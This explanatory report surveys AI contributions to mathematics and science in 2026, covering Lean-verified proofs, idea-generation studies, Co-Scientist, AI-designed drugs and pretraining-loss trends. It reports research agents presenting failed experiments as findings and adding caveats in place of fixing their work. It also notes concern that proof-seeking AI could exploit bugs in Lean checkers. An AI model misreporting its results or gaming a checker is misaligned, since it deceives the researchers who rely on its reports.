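On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried.

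Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

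The successes include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. The model therefore made progress on at least 18% of the ones it tried, about twice its overall rate. AI made the ranking, and famous problems have a larger literature to draw on, but these figures don't suggest that the model succeeded only on problems mathematicians had barely studied.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Three in 722 is a low error rate, but it counts only errors found so far. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) had a Lean proof of their main result at release. By November the share was about 45%, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *...and the proof is checked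 in Lean*. The other manuscripts still depend on human readers to check them.

A person also needs to check that the statement written in Lean matches the original problem, because a correct Lean proof establishes only that statement. Buzzard noted that many of the October results had not yet gone through the full set of tests he recommends.

### A hypothesis about hard puzzles

AI found the central idea in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on its own. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n unknowns can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition mentions up to three unknowns, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the choices takes 2^n attempts, which is about 10^30 for 100 unknowns. The best earlier methods needed roughly 1.307^n steps, or about 400 billion for 100 unknowns.

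Researchers could keep lowering the base, from 2 to 1.307 and perhaps further. The hypothesis said that no method could lower the base past some limit above 1. Nobody had proved this assumption, but computer scientists relied on it to argue that many other problems are also hard.

AI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, from Anthropic, describes a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. For large enough puzzles, it is therefore faster than c^n for any fixed c above 1. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. People contributed mostly before and after the discovery. They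 had posed the problem and built up the theory around it, and within days of the release several researchers posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

The result does not settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous question. Settling it would require a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows only like a fixed power of n, or a proof that no such method exists. The result also may not lead to a useful program, since the new method may be faster than the old ones only on puzzles far larger than anyone needs to solve.

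Two other results from October show the same gap between theory and use. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Computer scientists had assumed that the work must grow essentially as n² for the first and n³ for the second. An internal Anthropic model proved both assumptions wrong, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened its proof. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before allowing for any extra overhead. Later work may lower the exponents further.

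### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is only 38,263 too high. Mathematicians want to know how large that error can become.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the inputs that make the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes, equal zero lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. If true, this claim, the Riemann hypothesis, would give the best possible bound on the error in estimating the number of primes up to x, which would grow only about as fast as the square root of x (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which guarantees only that the error grows more slowly than x raised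 to some power below 1. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought even that was "complete science fiction".

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his account of how he and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for different mathematical objects, called function fields, and one proof, by Sergei Stepanov, is fairly simple. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for ordinary numbers.

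Alpöge writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Stepanov's argument depends on counting how many times a function is zero at the same point, but this has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the effect with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He counts tens of similar suggestions.

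The proof took months of guided work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it, unlike other recent AI results. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. That seems a fair reading of this proof, but it doesn't apply to AI mathematics in general, because a model found the 3-SAT algorithm without human input.

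Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). There is no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Experts understood little of the short outline Alpöge published with the code. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

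Volunteers checked the code within a day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they had to establish four things:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
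3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two separate programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's official checker accepted the proof, as did several independent ones written in different programming languages.

The last check needed such care because AI had also made it easier to find bugs in the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in newly found bugs in Lean and similar software in 2026. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but had just written a checker that is formally proven not to accept false theorems. It was one of two such checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

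A proof written for people was harder to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Fluids and mismatched proofs

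On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a "blow-up"). The proof shows that blow-ups can happen. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over who deserved the credit.

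On the same day, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published blow-up results for several related equations with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that they had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with significant help from AI. The approach builds a flow by repeatedly adding finer ripples, which the larger movements amplify. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up without an outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's.

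Checking a proof in Lean does not verify the written version of it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which finds that OpenAI's Lean proof and written proof do not correspond. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can repair or replace parts of it. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checked a valid proof of it, but someone who studies the written version may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

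### Answers, methods and questions

A discovery in mathematics can be an answer to an existing question, a method that works on other problems, or a question or concept that starts a new line of research. The evidence of discoveries by AI is very different for each kind.

AI can answer questions that other people have posed. Only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples, which a large search can sometimes turn up. Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also makes it harder to believe that the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it, because people had named the hypothesis in advance as a test. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the proof they expected one around 2035.

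Whether AI finds new methods is more debatable. The strategy in the November work on fluids was to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this one of the expected approaches. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he would not credit the solution itself to any human.

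Other cases look more original. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", since the AI had found that a human trick applied to these problems. Sauer also remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks each, so if originality requires a new method, much human work would fall short too. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to find many further uses for these ideas once they understand them.

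The best evidence for a new method is that someone else can use it, and there may already be one example. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins on 6 October, with a result on Stepanov determinants that OpenAI announced that day, and ends with the proof on 16 November. Alpöge describes one of the two ideas behind the proof as "already new and shocking" in its simplified setting. If OpenAI's result did supply part of the approach, an AI discovery helped produce a much larger one within six weeks. This would be an example of how old ideas make new ones easier to find in the idea production function. Marcus objects that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the Riemann proof, which is true but unsurprising two days after it appeared.

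Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already know from experience what fluid simulations can and cannot do, so Tao thought the problem was valuable mainly for the ideas mathematicians would develop while solving it. Fewer people may try to solve it once the answer is known. Aaronson notes that this loss would matter less if AI also took over understanding and applying the ideas.

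There is little evidence that AI can pose fruitful questions. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems it gave its model, and people had posed all the famous ones described here. A person also posed at least one notable follow-up question. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) asks mathematicians to use AI to connect an older problem with recent work ruling out a troublesome kind of zero of functions related to the zeta function. The aim is to improve human understanding.

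This may reflect what companies asked for more than what AI can do. A solution to a known problem is easy to announce, whereas it may take decades to learn whether a new question was worth asking. Claude's 17-million-line proof must also contain many new intermediate statements, so Claude did pose questions of some kind. It is not known whether any of them matter outside the proof. A fairer test would be to give a model a field but no problem, and see whether mathematicians take up the questions it proposes.

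The difference would matter if AI did all the research. Mathematicians have left many open problems, and AI could work through them for some time. After that, progress would depend on new questions, and if only people could come up with good ones, they could again limit how fast research advances.

### Why these fields suit AI

When a computer can check proofs, a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works, without anyone reading the failures. Developers can also use the results in training, by reinforcing whatever led to accepted proofs. People spent years checking Thomas Hales's proof about stacked oranges, but checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was hundreds of times longer than most books took a day, because its author had already put it in a form that computers could read.

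The work also requires almost nothing besides thought, so AI can do nearly every step from question to answer. The attempts do not depend on each other, so a company with enough chips can run them all at once. At three hours each, 4,000 attempts would take about 16 months one after another, but only an afternoon in parallel.

Some parallel work is duplicated. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other, and two groups published blow-up results on the same day in September. Rival human teams also work on the same famous problems, so this doesn't show that λ is lower for AI. But when every company has a similar model and the same target problems, a second company adds fewer discoveries than its computing power would suggest.

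People still have to understand the results before they can use them, and that is slow. Tao ranks the three main results of 20 November by how well mathematicians have understood them. The proof for fluids without friction is readable, the Navier–Stokes proof needs a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof exists only as code. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on its results.

A 9% success rate is very good when each failed attempt costs a few hundred dollars and nobody has to read it, but it would be much less useful if each attempt needed a two-year animal study.

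## Can AI find and test new ideas in the experimental sciences?

A computer can check a finished proof, but in most sciences researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, such as whether a drug will shrink a tumour. One experiment may take months. An AI that produces thousands of ideas is therefore useful only if many of them are good, or if it can pick out the good ones or make the experiments faster.

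### AI ideas before and after a trial

The best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas is dated, because it used a model from 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in natural language processing to write one research idea each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and software rewrote all the ideas in the same style. In 298 reviews, 79 experts then scored the ideas without knowing which were human and which were AI. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The differences in feasibility and overall quality were small enough to be due to chance.

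The contest was somewhat uneven. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted those it ranked highest, whereas each person contributed one. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared their judgments of the best and worst ideas, the groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

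Ratings like these measure how good an idea sounds. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the earlier study to carry out. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether each idea came from AI or a person.

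| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but not that they were worse than the human ideas. All the projects were about prompting language models, a narrow field in which researchers can test ideas cheaply on a computer.

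### Two hundred ideas out of four thousand

Generating more ideas does not help much if they repeat earlier ones. Of the 4,000 ideas the AI produced on each topic in 2024, only about 200 were clearly distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repeats.

This is rare evidence on λ, the exponent for duplicated work, when the researchers are copies of one model. If 4,000 attempts give 200 distinct ideas, λ averages about 0.64 over the whole run, not far below the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. But the count of distinct ideas had levelled off by the end, so the next thousand attempts would have added very few. A company could vary the prompts, topics and models, and would presumably do better.

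Newer models still generate repetitive ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, using five models and five ways of organising them. On a measure of how much texts differ in meaning, the AI ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same research area. This held in every field except mathematics. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, so a bigger model alone does not seem to solve the problem.

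Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas stay closer to the literature they start from than later human papers do. That result is less convincing, because the way the comparison was set up partly produces it. Distance was measured from a set of five papers, and the AI was given all five, whereas a human paper had to cite only one of them.

### The right problem and the wrong approach

Another way to judge AI ideas is to see whether they anticipate what people do next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that people in those fields wrote in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. When the researchers had two models generate up to 17 times as many proposals, the match barely improved.

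The models matched people's choice of problem far more often than their choice of method. One such problem was how an AI model of an environment can adapt when that environment changes. The human researchers changed the network by training small additions to it. One AI proposal left the network unchanged and attached a store of past observations, though another used the human approach. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) also mentions several cases in which a model arrived at the same idea as a recent paper.

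To test whether ideas that nobody else had were good ones, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers score 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the proposals nearly as high as the papers for presentation (58 against 63), but much lower for likelihood of success (50 against 71). Proposals that resembled no human paper were rated least likely to succeed, at 47, so they look more like weak ideas than missed opportunities.

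There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. People had already done the research in the human papers and found it worth writing up, which ought to help those papers' scores for expected success. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI work, so the test was not very blind. Most of the six models were small, and the best-rated, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on soundness and contribution and trailed by only nine points on expected success. Resemblance to human work was also a poor guide to quality, since the model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest ratings.

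AI doesn't yet seem to be good at recognising its own best ideas. If it were, generating thousands would be worthwhile despite the repetition. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), active researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-generated ideas. The judgments of 14 models differed from theirs, especially on whether an idea was feasible. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI judgments of ideas with the papers that later appeared, and found that AI judges overrated ideas that sounded novel and underrated those that anticipated later research.

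### From idea to finished paper

Some systems go on to do the research as well. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, works in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four stages:

1. A language model proposes research directions, each with a plan for experiments, and searches the literature to discard ideas that are too close to existing work.
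2. It writes code and runs the experiments. In the more independent version, it tries many variants as branches of a tree and continues from the best one.
3. It writes a paper section by section from its notes and plots, looking up references as it goes.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper. This reviewer agrees with real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other.

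The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6. The team withdrew it as planned, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers by people. People picked the most promising results at each stage but did not edit the papers. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

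Later systems do much better when a program can score the result. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that tried 107 problems from recent AI papers and improved on the best human result in 86 of them. The average improvement was 25%. Its papers also got higher ratings than accepted conference papers, but the reviewers were AI systems.

Open research questions are harder for AI when no score measures progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credit for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear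 rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and chose research directions similar to the human authors'. Then they tested their hypotheses on small, artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that human reviewers later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

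Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. Companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the contrast with ScientistTwo fits the results from mathematics. AI does well when it can measure whether an attempt is an improvement, but has trouble deciding by itself what would count as an answer.

### Hypotheses for the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and AI agents running on Google's Gemini model search the literature and draft hypotheses. Some agents criticise the drafts. Others run a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated scientific debate to pick each winner, and gives each hypothesis a rating like a chess player's. The system then refines and combines the top-rated hypotheses and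 enters the new versions in the tournament. The scientist can step in at any point. Google published the system in Nature in May 2026 and announced plans to open it to individual researchers, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

The most detailed test concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used Co-Scientist, an AI system, to search for existing drugs that might also work against it. Cancer specialists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates, and five were tested in the laboratory. Three of the five stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish. But using the most striking of these, binimetinib, against leukaemia was not a new idea. Doctors had already tried it alone in leukaemia patients, with limited success, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it to a different group of patients.

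The team then asked the AI for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts selected three of its suggestions to test, and one, KIRA6, worked. In one type of leukaemia cell, it took effect at an eighteenth of the dose that affected the non-leukaemic cells used for comparison, so there might be a dose that harms the cancer and spares healthy tissue. But in two of the other three types, the effective dose was about five and ten times higher than for the comparison cells, so KIRA6 would be of interest for only some patients, if any. The team stresses that results in cultured cells do not guarantee that a drug will work in patients.

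In a study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, Co-Scientist suggested three regulators of gene activity that might drive the scarring, along with drugs that act on them. Drugs for two of the three regulators reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer drug. PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the ideas came from a single prompt.

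These are real findings, and one or two hits out of three looks like a good rate for untested ideas. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because experts chose which suggestions to test, and the leukaemia experiments did not include a comparison set of drugs that experts had picked without AI.

### Was the answer already in the literature?

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns the spread of genes for antibiotic resistance. Some stretches of DNA travel between bacteria in virus-like shells. They make the head of the shell themselves but need a tail from a virus to get into a cell, and a given tail fits only certain bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had worked out that the same DNA reaches many different species by using tails from many different viruses. Before publishing this, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, which returned the same explanation as its top-ranked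 hypothesis after two days. José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team had needed years to reach it.

The system had more help than this suggests. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits." According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. New Scientist, in a passage quoted by the forum user noggin scratcher, reported that the material included the team's 2023 paper, which already described how these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers had assumed that the DNA could take tails only from a virus infecting the same cell, but later found that it also picks up tails floating outside the cell. The AI may have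 reached the right answer because it overlooked this assumption, which had held the researchers back.

This makes the result less original but not worthless. Much invention consists of combining things that other people have already published, and the researchers had the same pieces to work with. The comparison of two days with several years is more misleading. Those years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, and the team would have needed them even if the AI had suggested the hypothesis on the first morning. The team also knew the answer when it read the AI's list, whereas a laboratory that doesn't know the answer has to decide which of the suggestions deserves a year of work.

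*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against treating an idea as a discovery just because a laboratory can test it. Some systems, such as Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse, also interpret the laboratory's data and revise their hypotheses in response. But Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes this cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back as "often anecdotal", because each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer.

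### Drugs in patients and storms at sea

Clinical trials give a much firmer measure of success than experiments in a dish. The best-known case of an AI-designed drug in trials is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped design the molecule and choose its target, a protein called TNIK. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives the choice of TNIK as an example of a hypothesis from text mining and other data. Nature Medicine published a trial of the drug with 71 patients in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising but needs a larger trial, because each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, the margins of error overlap, and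 the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further, succeeding in two large final-stage trials that its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025. But its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, and an approved drug already acted on the same target. There have been failures too. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug it had found with AI, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit faded in longer follow-up.

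A 2024 count of drugs from AI companies found that 80–90% had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% of ten drugs succeeded, close to the usual rate. If those rates hold up, each AI-designed molecule has perhaps 1.7 times the usual chance of reaching the market. That improvement would be valuable, but it comes from making better molecules. These results are not yet evidence that AI understands disease better than people do, and the trials take as long as ever.

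Weather forecasting shows what AI can do when results come quickly. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of past weather, and researchers can check its predictions against each new storm within days. DeepMind reported in 2025 that the model's five-day forecasts of storm paths were about as accurate as the 3.5-day forecasts of a leading European system. In that year's Atlantic season, the model also predicted storm paths better than the main American weather model. People who live on a coast can use an extra day and a half of warning immediately. But the model improves prediction without giving other researchers a new explanation of how hurricanes work to build on.

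### Two claims that did not hold up

In May 2025, MIT asked for a paper to be withdrawn that had looked like the best evidence that AI speeds up laboratory research. An MIT doctoral student had released it in November 2024. According to the paper, an unnamed American company gave more than 1,000 scientists access, at randomly chosen times, to an AI tool for designing materials, and those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. After an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research.

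The paper has been disowned, so its figures are not evidence that AI helps laboratories or that it fails to help them. It had seemed to be the only large randomised study of the question, and without it there is no good estimate of how many more discoveries a laboratory makes when it adopts AI. Prominent economists had praised the paper before anyone looked closely at the data, perhaps because its numbers were so plausible.

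The A-Lab case is different because the experiments really took place. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported in Nature that a robotic laboratory under AI control had, in 17 days, made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray scattering patterns. A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that in most cases the predicted compound had two metals in separate, regular positions, but the metals in the actual powder had probably mixed at random, forming versions chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could have analysed the samples more carefully, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can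 do.

The robots did make powders around the clock with little human help, which supports the claim that AI can speed up the physical part of some experiments. But the case is strong evidence against the claim that AI could then check its own results. A-Lab's software had no safeguard like the proof checker Lean, which rejects false proofs, so human specialists had to find the problem after publication.

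### More papers on fewer topics

If AI were already speeding up science as a whole, we should see it in what scientists produce. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. Most of this AI was older than today's language models. Scientists who adopt AI may also have bigger laboratories, more data or more ambition, so we can't conclude that AI tripled their output.

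A likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws researchers to the same well-studied questions. But AI can also supply missing data and draw researchers to areas that lacked it. Hill and Stein found that after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose shape had been unknown, compared with those whose shape was already on record.

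Bazzichi and colleagues add an economic reason why companies might turn to safer research. In their model, a firm can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which usually works but gains little, or from distant fields, which usually fails but pays well when it works. AI makes the distant combinations easier, so at first firms try more of them. But AI also helps rivals replace each invention sooner, which leaves less time to profit from it. Once AI does enough of the research, firms can go back to small steps. Knowledge may still grow faster because the small steps come more often, though in some simulations its growth slows. The model isn't based on data, but it shows that innovation can increase while radical innovation declines.

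Language models have raised output further. A December 2025 study in Science by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million papers on three preprint servers. Researchers who appeared to have started using language models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over half more on the biology and social science servers. The gains were largest for researchers who probably did not speak English as a first language, which is a real benefit. But the study also found that polished writing was no longer a sign of good work. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among papers written with it.

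None of these studies shows that discoveries have risen along with papers. Some of the extra papers surely contain results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, while others split the same results into smaller pieces or add to reviewers' workload. We would expect a rise in papers if AI had mainly made writing and data analysis easier.

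## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI research is one of the first fields where AI could speed up discovery, because its experiments run on computers and its researchers can use the models they build. If that is happening, new models should be improving faster than they did before AI could do much of the work. Recent data from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they are, but it is harder to show that AI is the reason. Nearly all the data come from the companies themselves, which have a motive to exaggerate their progress to attract investors and a motive to play it down to avoid regulation.

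### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage alone.

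Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 90% has a loss of only 0.11. If the average loss falls by 0.1, the probability of the right token has typically risen by about a tenth.

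Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards loss as the key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gets from learning to predict. The loss on a fixed text can also distinguish a better model from a worse one when a benchmark no longer can because every new model gets nearly everything right.

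### The break in February 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits these figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster.

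The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times. Even the low end is surprising, because equal reductions in loss normally take larger and larger multiples of computing power. Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws, which describe this relationship, suggest a slowdown.

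Measurement problems could account for some of the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several objections. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for this. But that change came almost two years before the break, so it could make the earlier trend look too flat but would not explain why loss later fell so fast.

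The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's sample even if they had not improved much at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested a similar worry on 19 models that anyone can download. The models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed whichever kind he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models could still be different.

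### A backlog of human research

AI may have helped OpenAI find better training methods. But OpenAI may also have used more computing power, or applied a backlog of ideas that people had already worked out.

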